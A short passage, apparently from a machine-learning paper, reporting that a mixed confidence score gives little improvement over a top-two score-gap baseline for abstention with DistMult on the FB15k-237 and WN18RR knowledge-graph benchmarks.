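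The revised experiments on prediction errors gave little support to the mixture. Using separate validation data, Lee chose a weight of 0, which is coverage alone, for all three DistMult runs on FB15k-237 and a weight of 0.8 for all three on WN18RR. When the system answered 85% of the WN18RR queries, the mixture had an average error rate of 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for a score that uses only the gap between the model's two highest-scoring answers.
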